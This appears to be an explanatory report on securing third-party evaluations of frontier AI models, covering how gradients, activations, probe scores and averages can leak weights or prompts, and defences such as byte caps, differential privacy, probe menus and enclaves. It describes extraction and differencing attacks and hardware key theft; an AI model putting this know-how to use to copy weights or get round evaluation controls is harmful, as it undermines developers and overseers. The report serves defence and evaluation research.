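Gradients can make recovery even easier. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) begins with the linear model f(x) = w·x. Its gradient with respect to x is w, so a single gradient reveals every weight. Similarly, in the last layer of a language model, the gradient of one token's logit with respect to h is that token's row of W. Each gradient would reveal 8,192 weights exactly, whereas an attacker who has only logits is left with the unknown table G.

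Milli and colleagues then prove a result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units,

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(aᵢ·x, 0).

A unit adds wᵢaᵢ to the gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off. For example, suppose the function is max(3x₁, 0) + max(2x₁ + 2x₂, 0). At the input (1, −2), only the first unit is on, and the gradient is (3, 0). At (1, 0), both are on, and the gradient is (5, 2). The difference, (2, 2), is the second unit's weights. The algorithm recovers the whole network by finding the points where units switch on or off. The number of gradients it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden units and doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others', so there cannot be more hidden units than input dimensions.

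Training a copy to match the gradients is less exact, but it also worked on small image classifiers and took orders of magnitude fewer queries than training a copy to match the outputs. Later researchers extended exact recovery to deeper ReLU networks and approximated the gradients by changing the inputs slightly and observing the outputs. Kim and Kim cite further extensions from 2025 and 2026, including to recurrent networks and to networks that return only a label.

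According to Carlini and colleagues, no method available in 2024 could extract a production language model. Such models are far larger than the networks in the extraction experiments, accept tokens rather than arbitrary numbers as input, use activation functions other than ReLU, contain attention and normalisation, and return outputs of limited precision.

An instrumentation interface could remove one of these obstacles. If evaluators may steer with vectors of their own choice, they can feed arbitrary numbers into the middle of the model. They could also measure gradients that the interface does not return. Adding a small multiple c of a vector v to an activation h changes an output number F by about

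ΔF ≈ c·(v · ∂F/∂h),

so 8,192 independent choices of v would reveal the full gradient. The other obstacles would remain, and nobody has published an extraction of a large language model by this route. But a provider that refuses to return gradients while allowing unlimited steering has protected less than it may think.

Attribution scores disclose much less than the gradients behind them. Gradient-times-input reduces the 8,192 numbers in each token's gradient to a single score, and a list of the ten most important tokens omits most of these scores. Gradients with respect to the weights can expose a layer's input. For a linear map y = Wx, the gradient with respect to W is the gradient with respect to y multiplied by xᵀ, so anyone who receives it can read off x up to a constant factor. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) cites several earlier attacks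 that reconstructed training examples, including text, from gradients.

### Probe scores and averages

A probe score is a single number, but the evaluator can ask for many of them. If the evaluator chooses 8,192 probes and writes their weights as the rows of a table P, the scores for one token are

s = Px + b.

The evaluator knows P and b, and if the probes are independent,

x = P⁻¹(s − b).

A token's full activation can be recovered from 8,192 scores. In the simplest case, a "probe" with a 1 in the seventh position and zeros elsewhere returns the seventh number of the activation. If the interface returns a probability p instead of the score s, the score can still be recovered, apart from rounding, because s = ln(p/(1 − p)). The same algebra applies to a model of any size.

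Recovering weights this way would take so many requests that a provider could easily notice. To reconstruct one square map, about 0.1% of the model, the evaluator would need 8,192 scores for each of 8,192 tokens at both ends of the map, or about 134 million scores in total.

The risk depends on whether the evaluator knows which directions in activation space the signals measure. An evaluator that supplies its own 20 probes learns 20 numbers about each activation and knows the direction each one describes. If the provider supplies the probes and keeps their weights secret, the evaluator doesn't know which directions the numbers describe. Sparse-autoencoder features are similar, because rebuilding an activation from its feature strengths requires the decoder. If the provider publishes the decoder, anyone with the feature strengths can rebuild the activation, apart from the reconstruction error.

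Averages hide individual activations only if the evaluator cannot compare overlapping requests. If μ is the mean over N readings and μ′ is the mean after removing one of them, the missing reading is

x = Nμ − (N − 1)μ′.

Two harmless-looking averages thus disclose one raw activation. Rounding limits this, because the calculation multiplies any error in the means by about N.

### Architecture and material for imitation

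An evaluator can read the model's width and number of layers directly from raw activations and layer-by-layer results. Routing counts show the number of experts. They also show how many experts process each token, because the counts in a layer add up to that number times the number of tokens.

These details can be enough to estimate a model's size. A standard transformer with L layers and width d has roughly 12Ld² weights in its layers. For the example model, this gives 12 × 80 × 8,192², or about 64 billion, and the tables for embeddings and logits add 2 billion. The model actually has 70 billion weights. The formula does not work for models with experts, whose size also depends on the number and size of the experts.

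Activations also contain information about a network's accuracy, though in one test they gave away only slightly more than outputs did. Sarangi and colleagues trained a system to predict small networks' test accuracy from their responses to a few hundred inputs. For transformers that classify handwritten digits, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.920 when the system used activations, compared with 0.898 for an earlier method that used only outputs.

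A competitor may be able to copy a model without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce an existing model's answers. Text provides only the chosen token at each position, while full logits provide the original model's scores for all 128,000 candidates. Finlayson and colleagues note that developers can use such outputs for distillation. Activations would provide a training target for every layer, so a developer could train the layers separately, as Sarangi and colleagues did with their tiny networks.

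It is unclear how much this would help someone imitate a frontier model. Carlini and colleagues also leave open whether extracting weights is a greater threat than distillation through an ordinary API. Any customer can already collect text from a commercial model, probably far more than an evaluation produces, so the additional risk from an interface comes from full logits and activations rather than from the text.

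### The text of the prompt

Activations can also give away the prompt that produced them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at their last token. The proof treats the distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either for all choices of weights or for only a vanishingly small fraction of them. They construct one choice of weights for which the activations differ, so the distance cannot be zero everywhere. They then show that ordinary training does not move a model to weights where the distance is zero.

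The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so the researchers also looked for collisions in real models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the smallest distance between two prompts' last-token activations was 0.005 after the first layer and 3.975 after the last, both far above the collision threshold of 0.000001.

Their algorithm recovers the prompt one token at a time. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, then moves on to the second. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts tested, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered all 50 of the ten-token prompts tested on compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

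Słowikowski and Majewski used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, depending on how many candidates they checked. Most errors involved common short words, and they recovered almost all the words that carried the meaning. Their method can also detect its own errors, because a wrong token does not reproduce the activations.

Both methods require the model's weights, because they run the model on each candidate. They also require activations at every position. Recovering a prompt from the last activation alone is possible in theory, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. Someone without the weights could instead train a model to reconstruct text approximately from activations, as Li and colleagues did for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 8.8 million passages. An interface that returned raw activations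 would supply the many pairs of texts and activations this training requires.

The leak matters when the prompt contains text the evaluator did not write, such as the provider's hidden instructions or a conversation with a real user. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or sends activations is in effect handling the user's text and should have the same data-protection duties. The leak also means that evaluators cannot hide test questions from the provider by sending them as activations, because the provider has the weights.

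Even a few logits reveal something about the input. *What do your logits know?* found that the values for the top 20 tokens were enough to predict, better than chance, many attributes of the input that the question had not asked about. Larger sets of logits gave more accurate predictions.

### Which signals disclose the most?

The table ranks the signals by how much they could reveal to an evaluator with unlimited requests. Weight recovery is still mostly theoretical or limited to tiny networks, and only the entry for full logits is based on weights extracted from production models.

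| Signal | What it can disclose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of the model's linear maps, or their joint sums | The weights of those maps | Proved by algebra; shown on networks of width 4 (Sarangi and colleagues) |
| Gradients with respect to activations, or unlimited steering | Rows of the final layer; possibly other weights | Final layer proved by algebra; full recovery proved for one hidden layer, with approximate copies of small image classifiers (Milli and colleagues) |
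| Raw residual-stream activations | Width, number of layers, prompt text and targets for imitation; possibly weights | Prompt recovery shown on open models of up to 8 billion parameters (Nikolaou and colleagues); no recovery of a large model's weights |
| Scores from 8,192 evaluator-chosen probes | The same as raw activations, for the tokens scored | Proved by algebra |
| Full logits | Width, most of the final layer, a signature and material for imitation | Proved; shown on production models (Carlini and colleagues) |
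| Mean and covariance at one place | Width and typical state; single activations if requests overlap | Proved by algebra |
| Routing counts | Number of experts, and how many process each token | Follows from the format |
| Log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens | Some attributes of the input and material for imitation | Shown with probes that imitate real APIs (*What do your logits know?*) |
| Short attribution summaries | Which parts of the prompt mattered; number of layers if listed by layer | Follows from the format |
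| Average score from one secret probe | One number per request | Follows from the format |

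## How can the leak be limited?

To limit the leak, a provider has to restrict what leaves the protected environment. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes doing this with a "governed egress pipeline". Such a pipeline could include seven controls.

| Control | What it guarantees | What it costs the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total bytes | No more data leaves than the cap allows | No raw activations for large sets of prompts |
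| Minimum group size | No single answer covers fewer prompts than the minimum | Rare events are hard to trace to a prompt |
| Rounding | Fewer bits in each number | Very little, unless the steps are coarse |
| Added noise | With differential privacy, a limit on what results reveal about any one prompt | Accuracy, mainly for small groups |
| Fixed menu of probes | Measurements along only a few directions | Unexpected findings are hard to follow up |
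| Query budget | A limit on the number of answers | Fewer analyses |
| Review of code and results | Nothing formal, but reviewers can stop requests outside the agreed scope | Delay, and exposure of the evaluator's methods |

### Caps on total bytes

A byte cap limits the leak however an attacker encodes the data. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot steal more than 10 GB. A cap of 1 GB is about 0.7% of the example model's 140 GB, so it rules out a full copy.

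A 1 GB cap leaves a smaller safety margin than the model's full size suggests, because the weights can be compressed. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model 16-fold with little loss of accuracy after some retraining. The same compression would reduce the example model to 8.75 GB, and the researchers suspect that larger models can shrink considerably further.

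Plenty of other things fit into 1 GB.

| Data | Size | Amount that fits into 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Probe directions | 16 KB each | 61,000 |
| Raw activations from one layer | 16 KB per token | 61,000 tokens |
| Full logits | 256 KB per token | 3,900 tokens |
| Scores from one probe | 4 bytes per token | 250 million tokens |
| Text | About 17 bits per token | 470 million tokens |

A cap on the number of bits released limits copying of the weights, because a copy has a known minimum size. The cap doesn't limit the value of what leaks, which depends on the information those bits contain. For example, the model's width fits into two bytes, and a provider may care more about leaking it than about leaking 470 million tokens of text, although the text could also help a competitor train an imitation.

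Rinberg and colleagues tested how much a few bits can convey. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem, asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and then revised its answer. On easier benchmarks, Haiku then solved between 23% and 72% of the problems that it had first failed and Opus could solve, compared with between 7% and 38% on harder ones.

When Haiku answered its own questions, it did nearly as well as with Opus's answers on most benchmarks, and better on two, so most of the improvement did not come from Opus. Opus also had the correct answers for reference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits can carry much of a large model's ability.

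Compression makes a cap less burdensome but also less protective. Rinberg and colleagues used language models adapted to the topic to compress chat text losslessly to about a tenth of its size. An evaluator could then receive the same transcripts under a stricter cap. But if the cap stayed at 1 GB, it would let through about 4.7 billion tokens.

A 1 GB cap leaves room for covariances, sparse-autoencoder features or probe scores from the evaluation of 1,000 prompts and 500,000 tokens. However, the evaluator could get raw activations from one layer for only about an eighth of the tokens.

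### Minimum group sizes and differencing

Statistical agencies often withhold figures that cover too few people, and an interface can apply the same rule to prompts. With a minimum of 50 prompts, an evaluator could get the mean probe score of 100 prompts but not the score of a single prompt.

An evaluator can get around the rule with the subtraction from the last section, which recovers one prompt's value from the mean over n prompts, mₙ, and the mean without that prompt, mₙ₋₁:

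x = n·mₙ − (n − 1)·mₙ₋₁.

Suppose 100 prompts have a mean score of 0.300, and 99 of them have a mean of 0.293. The remaining prompt's score is 100 × 0.300 − 99 × 0.293 = 0.993. Because the means are rounded to three decimals, this could be off by up to 0.1, but the score was still clearly high.

Requiring any two groups to differ by at least two prompts doesn't prevent the leak either. Suppose prompts a, b and c have scores of 3, 7 and 5. The totals are 10 for a and b, 12 for b and c, and 8 for a and c. Any two of these groups differ by two prompts, but an evaluator can still calculate the score of a as (10 + 8 − 12)/2 = 3. In general, the means of n suitably chosen groups give n equations that can be solved for n unknown values.

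Non-overlapping groups prevent this, because each prompt counts towards only one answer. But the evaluator has to choose the groups in advance and cannot group prompts by language and later regroup the same prompts by topic.

The prompts in a group must also differ from each other, because the mean over 1,000 copies of one prompt is that prompt's value. If 1,000 prompts share only their first 20 tokens, their activations at those positions are still identical, whatever comes afterwards. An interface that averages activations position by position would therefore have to check for shared beginnings as well as repeated prompts.

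Even a well-enforced minimum group size makes some investigations impossible. If one prompt in a group of 50 triggers a backdoor, the evaluator cannot tell which one. A provider could reduce this problem by allowing individual results for a small number of prompts.

### How much noise is enough?

Random noise protects against differencing because the subtraction magnifies it. Suppose the interface adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each mean over 1,000 prompts. The recovered score then has an error of about 1,000 × 0.001 × √2, or 1.4, which makes it useless if scores lie between 0 and 1. The noise barely affects the evaluator's own result. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the choice of prompts already makes the mean uncertain by about 0.01.

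This protection fails if the evaluator can repeat the requests and get fresh noise each time. Averaging 10,000 repeats of both requests would cut the error from 1.4 to 0.014. The interface could return the same noisy answer to identical requests, but an evaluator could make slightly different requests instead.

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors cannot protect individual records against many different requests. In their setting, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, and an attacker asks how many people in a chosen group have a 1. If every answer is wrong by much less than √n, an attacker who asks about enough random groups can efficiently reconstruct nearly all the bits. The attacker looks for a set of bits consistent with all the approximate answers, and any such set must be close to the true one. An attacker with unlimited computing power and requests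 can also succeed against larger errors, unless the errors grow in proportion to n.

The result applies to an interface that reports how many prompts in a group a probe flagged. With 10,000 prompts, √n is 100, so the errors would have to be roughly that large to stop an evaluator who asks about many groups from working out which prompts the probe flagged. An error of 100 changes the overall rate by only one percentage point, which may not matter, but it would hide a set of 50 alarming prompts.

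### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a way to choose the noise and keep track of the total risk. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in only one record. A randomised procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so the result reveals very little about that record.

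If each score is between 0 and 1, changing one of n prompts moves the mean score by at most 1/n. Adding Laplace noise with scale 1/(nε) to the mean then satisfies the definition. With 1,000 prompts and ε = 0.1, the typical error is 0.01.

A mean activation needs much more noise, because changing one prompt can change all 8,192 numbers. The usual method, which adds Gaussian noise, also allows a small probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 prompts, ε = 1 and a failure probability of one in a million, the noise vector would be roughly as long as a single activation vector. An evaluator who needs only a probe score should therefore request that instead of the mean activation.

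Differential privacy also bounds the total leak from repeated requests by adding up their values of ε. Ten requests at ε = 0.1 use up a total budget of 1. This bound holds even if the evaluator chooses each request after seeing the previous answer.

The records are prompts, so the definition is useful when an evaluation includes conversations with real users, but it does not protect the model. An interface that ignored the prompts and returned the complete weights would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, because its output would be the same for D and D′. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, recommend "differential privacy for data", which fits the definition. Tlaie and Farrell also present differential privacy as protection for the model's structure, which the usual definition doesn't provide.

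Protecting parameters would require D and D′ to be two models instead of two sets of prompts, and someone would have to decide which models count as neighbours. If any two models did, replacing the model could change a mean score from 0 to 1, so Laplace noise at ε = 1 would need a scale of 1, as large as the whole range of scores. Adding prompts would not reduce this noise, because it shrinks each prompt's influence on the mean but not the influence of the weights, which affect every prompt.

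Such a strong guarantee would also defeat the purpose of the evaluation. At ε = 1, a test that flags an honest model 10% of the time could flag a deceptive one at most 27% of the time.

The alternative is to count models as neighbours only if their weights are very similar. This might require less noise, but somebody would have to prove how much a small change in the weights can change each signal, which is difficult for a deep network. The guarantee would also be weak, because it would only stop an evaluator from distinguishing the true weights from very similar ones, which would be good enough for a thief. A useful definition of neighbours would therefore have to specify which differences between models the interface should hide and which the evaluator is entitled to detect.

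### What noise and rounding do to a probe

Tlaie and Farrell propose noise and several other controls on outputs but do not measure how these controls affect accuracy. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain has demonstrated its governance layer, but the only measurements in their post are of speed.

A calculation for an idealised probe gives some idea of how much noise impairs the detection of deceptive answers. Suppose the probe's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 2 points higher for deceptive answers than for honest ones. The interface adds independent normal noise to each score, and the evaluator sets the threshold so that 1% of honest answers are wrongly flagged as deceptive.

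| Standard deviation of the noise | AUC | Deceptive answers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 8% |

Noise as large as the natural spread of the scores halves the detection rate but lowers the AUC much less. A provider that reported only the AUC would make the noise look less harmful than it is. Real scores may not be normally distributed, so an evaluator would have to repeat the comparison with a real probe.

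Rounding distorts the scores less. Steps of size Δ add an error of about 0.29Δ, or 0.14 points for half-point steps. Sixteen such steps cover a range of 8 points, so each score takes 4 bits instead of 32.

Rounding provides little secrecy if the evaluator can shift the scores before the interface rounds them. Suppose a score of 0.537 comes back as 0.5. If the evaluator adds 0.01 to the probe's constant b, the result is still 0.5. If they add 0.02, it becomes 0.6, so the original score must lie between 0.53 and 0.54. More shifts would reveal more digits, so a provider that relies on rounding should keep b fixed.

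### Fixed menus of probes

A fixed menu of probes prevents evaluators from reconstructing an activation by choosing thousands of their own. With a menu of 20 probes, they get only 20 numbers for an activation made up of 8,192 numbers, however often they query it. Hurel and colleagues similarly recommend limiting API access to what a defined evaluation task requires.

A menu also allows a much lower byte cap. If the interface rounds scores to 4 bits, 20 probes on 500,000 tokens produce 5 MB of data. The provider could also return raw activations from one layer for 1,000 tokens chosen by the evaluator, which would add 16 MB. Those tokens would be enough to examine the most suspicious passages, but solving for one of the model's square maps would take 8,192 independent inputs, even if the evaluator also had the outputs. A 25 MB cap would cover both the scores and the activations, and is one-fortieth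 of the 1 GB in the earlier example.

The disadvantage is that an evaluator may discover something the menu has no probe for. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive terms could stop evaluators who work inside a company from pursuing unexpected findings. It recommends a procedure for requesting more access during the assessment, so that nobody has to foresee every need. An interface could use the same procedure for new probes. If evaluators added 20 a month, they would take 34 years to reach 8,192.

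### Budgets across sessions and evaluators

Controls that are adequate separately can fail together. For example, recovering a linear map by least squares requires the sums XXᵀ and YXᵀ. An interface that approved each request separately could release the two sums at different times, and the evaluator could then compute the map.

The same problem arises if two evaluators pool their results. One could request the mean over 100 prompts and the other the mean over 99 of them. If each evaluator gets fresh noise, a group of them could also average it away. Ten evaluators limited to 1 GB each could together extract 10 GB, more than the 8.75 GB needed for a copy of the model compressed 16-fold. A provider therefore needs one budget for the model as well as one for each evaluator. Successive versions of a model may have very similar weights, so a new version shouldn't automatically reset the budget.

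*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) describes a way to enforce such a budget. The document is an Internet-Draft, an individual's proposal to the body that develops internet standards, and has not been adopted as a standard. Das considers a requester whose identity is genuine and whose analysis is permitted, but who isn't entitled to the amount of data requested. The system may compute the result, but withholds it until it has checked the request against everything released before.

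Das points out that an attacker could restart the software, restore an older snapshot of the machine, run several copies at once or reuse an old authorisation, any of which could make the system use an outdated count of past releases. The count must therefore survive restarts and cover parallel sessions. Every other output channel needs the same control, including diagnostic tools, shared memory and telemetry, because an evaluator who can read activations from a debugging log can bypass the interface.

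Hurel and colleagues also warn that long-term access lets someone accumulate information gradually. They recommend logging sessions, reviewing query patterns, letting access expire automatically, and contractually prohibiting users from collecting outputs for distillation. Counting bytes can't show whether outputs are being collected for distillation or for an evaluation.

When evaluators share a budget, one group's requests leave less for the others. Das raises the possibility of someone deliberately exhausting another party's budget. Reserving a share for each evaluator would prevent that, but would leave each with less. The log is sensitive too, since a provider that can read it learns what every evaluator tested.

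### Reviewing code and results

A reviewer can reject requests that satisfy every numerical limit but have no plausible connection to the evaluation. Reviewing only the results is less effective. Software can check that a file contains 1,000 scores between 0 and 1, but neither a person nor a program can reliably tell whether someone hid other information in the last digits. Rounding removes those digits, and a reviewer can read the code to see how the scores were computed.

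*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the provider and the evaluator both approve all code before it runs. Each side can hide parts of its code if the software confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list. For example, hidden code may add two tables of numbers but may not open a network connection. This prevents hidden code from sending data out directly, but the code could still copy weights into the approved result, so an interface would also need to limit the result's format and size.

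Because both sides give approval before the computation, neither can block a result after seeing it. A provider that reviewed finished results could hold back embarrassing ones and claim they revealed too much about the model. With automatic rules, the risk is that a refusal can itself reveal information. If an interface withholds a count only when it is below 5, the evaluator learns from a refusal that the count is below 5. Refusals should therefore depend on the request rather than the answer wherever possible.

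Trask and colleagues tested the system on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation, assessed the model's answers. Gemini depended on proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

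The pilot returned ordinary evaluation results but no internal measurements. According to Trask and colleagues, the main bottleneck was the work of legal agreements and code review, not computing power. An agreed menu of analyses would reduce that work, because reviewers could approve each analysis once and evaluators could reuse it.

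## How can the analysis run without either side trusting the other?

Byte caps, budgets and code reviews offer no protection if whoever controls the computer can bypass them. A provider that ran the analysis on its own machines could read the evaluator's prompts, test a different model or invent the results. An evaluator that ran it could copy the weights. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on keeping test questions private, describes one solution, in which both sides give their secrets to a third party they trust.

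An enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read, replaces most of that trust with trust in hardware. It can also prove to outsiders which software it is running. Some cryptographic methods, such as computing on data without decrypting it (homomorphic encryption), need no special hardware. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes these methods as too immature for the scale and speed that AI models require.

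### How an enclave proves what it is running

The proof depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each processor. The processor derives a private key from them and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the processor creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. Someone who inspects the memory chips sees only scrambled data, and the key disappears when the enclave stops. Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU and the links between GPUs. The example model would need several GPUs, because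 its 140 gigabytes of weights do not fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100.

The enclave must then show what software it has loaded. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software even slightly. It adds each hash to a running record:

r′ = H(r ‖ H(s)),

where r is the old record, s is the next piece of software, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings together. The final record depends on every layer and on the order in which they loaded. With SHA-384, a common hash function, it takes up 48 bytes.

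The processor signs a report containing this record and a public key that the enclave generated when it started. Producing and checking such reports is called attestation. Anything encrypted with the public key can be read only inside the enclave.

The evaluator can't work out what the software does from its hash alone, so the developers have to publish the source code and make the build reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. The evaluator can then read the code, or pay somebody to read it, and confirm that the enclave is running it. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

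Before releasing any data, the provider and the evaluator each carry out the same checks:

1. Send the enclave a new random number and confirm that it appears in the report, which rules out an old report.
2. Check the signature against the chip maker's certificates.
3. Compare the hashes in the report with the expected ones.
4. If everything matches, encrypt the data for this enclave and send it.

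The provider can move a 140-gigabyte weights file before these checks are done. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the encrypted weights can be kept in ordinary cloud storage while a separate service holds the key. The enclave sends its report to that service, which checks it and returns the key, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.

Someone still has to rent the machine, but in the system that Trask and colleagues built, that party's only special privilege is being able to switch the enclave off.

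### What both sides still have to trust

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip maker. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who can certify a chip's key could, in principle, produce a valid report for any software without having the chip. Outsiders also can't inspect how Intel, AMD or Nvidia designed and manufactured a particular processor. Gloria Z considers this reliance on the chip maker the biggest problem with enclaves, especially for treaties between states that might pressure their own chip makers. An evaluator testing a commercial chatbot has less reason to fear interference by the chip maker.

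Evaluators cannot rebuild the lowest layers of firmware, the software built into the chip, because they are closed source. Trask and colleagues argue that a machine can't misreport its firmware version, because the version is bound into the key that signs the report. That protection has failed on at least one generation of hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the underlying secret from AMD's first processors of this type.

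Physical access makes attacks easier. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a processor and its memory and recovered keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. Some of these keys also let them undermine Nvidia's GPU protection. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that manufacturers have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in exchange for speed. The evaluator's prompts are therefore at greater risk if the machine is in the provider's building, and the weights are at greater risk if it is in the evaluator's. A data centre that belongs to neither avoids both problems, but its staff then have physical access.

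Using hardware from several makers helps with only some of these risks. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same audit on different makers' enclaves, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. An attacker would have to break every enclave to forge all the results, but only one to steal the weights or the prompts, since each enclave holds a copy.

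Both sides must also trust the code they agreed on, because an enclave will run a program even if it is harmful. The measurements may also be incomplete. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security company Trail of Bits, which identified unmeasured settings as a source of vulnerabilities. If the hash doesn't cover the setting that controls logging, an operator can turn logging on without changing the report.

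The provider can make mistakes with the key, too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could restart an old enclave with a known flaw. If the provider has forgotten to withdraw that enclave's approval, the enclave passes the check and receives the key. Anyone allowed to edit the list of approved enclaves can also approve a malicious one.

### The three parts of the 2026 proposal

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* combines confidential computing, or computing inside enclaves, with its Evaluation Instrumentation Interface and governed egress pipeline. Enclaves keep the machine's operator from reading the weights or the prompts, but they do not stop an approved program from printing out the weights. The interface rules out such programs, and the egress pipeline limits what evaluators can reconstruct by combining permitted signals.

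If an evaluator wanted the average score of a secret probe over 1,000 prompts, the enclave would decrypt the prompts and the probe, run the example model, score each token and compute the average. The egress software would check the request against the evaluator's budget, round the result and release it. Anyone watching the machine from outside would see encrypted data go in and a few bytes come out.

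The proposal includes a formal threat model, which specifies what attackers might do, and an analysis of the risks that remain. For ordinary use of a model in an enclave, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that no party trusts the others and that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host computer, network and storage. They mention interpretability research as another use for enclaves but leave it out of their analysis.

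The proposal also describes three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, with the aim of getting as many providers as possible to take part. The paper describes the hardware as ready for production and recommends a pilot facility with a limited scope to test safety-critical claims.

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, is less confident. In a position paper, it describes confidential computing as very difficult to use securely and says that mature software for combining attestation with the delivery of secrets is lacking. The two assessments are partly compatible. Cloud companies already sell enclaves that run large models, but an evaluator and a provider who rent one still have to assemble the components correctly, and few evaluators have that expertise.

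### Trials that returned ordinary test results

Researchers have published four trials of parts of this arrangement, using increasingly realistic models. Only the last included tools for measuring a model's internals.

| Trial | Model | Hardware | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | GPT-2 | Nvidia H100 | Results for five rows of biology data |
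| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits | Amazon enclaves without GPUs | One overall result per test |
| Double-blind evaluation, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One H100 | Benchmark results |
| Pour Demain on Tinfoil's platform, 2026 | GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters | Eight Nvidia H200s | Activations captured inside the enclave, and timings |

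The 2024 pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. It did not test whether the enclave could protect anything valuable, because the model, GPT-2, and the data were already public. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how a researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and data. Each organisation then reviewed and approved the code before the enclave ran it. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on the same call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing time. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which a provider of a closed model would not accept.

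Schnabl and colleagues added a way to check that the model customers use is the one that was audited. Their enclave signs a statement that links the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the result, and publishes it in a public log. When a customer uses the model, another enclave checks that the weights it has loaded have the same hash. This check works only if the provider also serves its customers from enclaves. An instrumentation interface could sign its probe scores in the same way.

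Their prototype was extremely slow because it had no GPU. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. At that speed, 500,000 tokens would take about three days instead of 41 minutes. The enclave was responsible for little of this, since the same processor cores managed only 2.04 tokens per second without it. Costs followed a similar pattern:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on a general-knowledge exam |
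|---|---|---|
| Enclave, no GPU | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, and the rest of the increase came from running without a GPU. The lower exam score came mostly from compressing the model to fit into memory.

The 2026 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the first in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google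 DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

The general design gives the evaluator aggregate benchmark metrics, but AVERI's staff also decrypted and graded the model's outputs. The evaluators received no internal measurements, so the trial shows only that a provider is willing to put a commercial model into a shared enclave, not that an instrumentation interface would work there.

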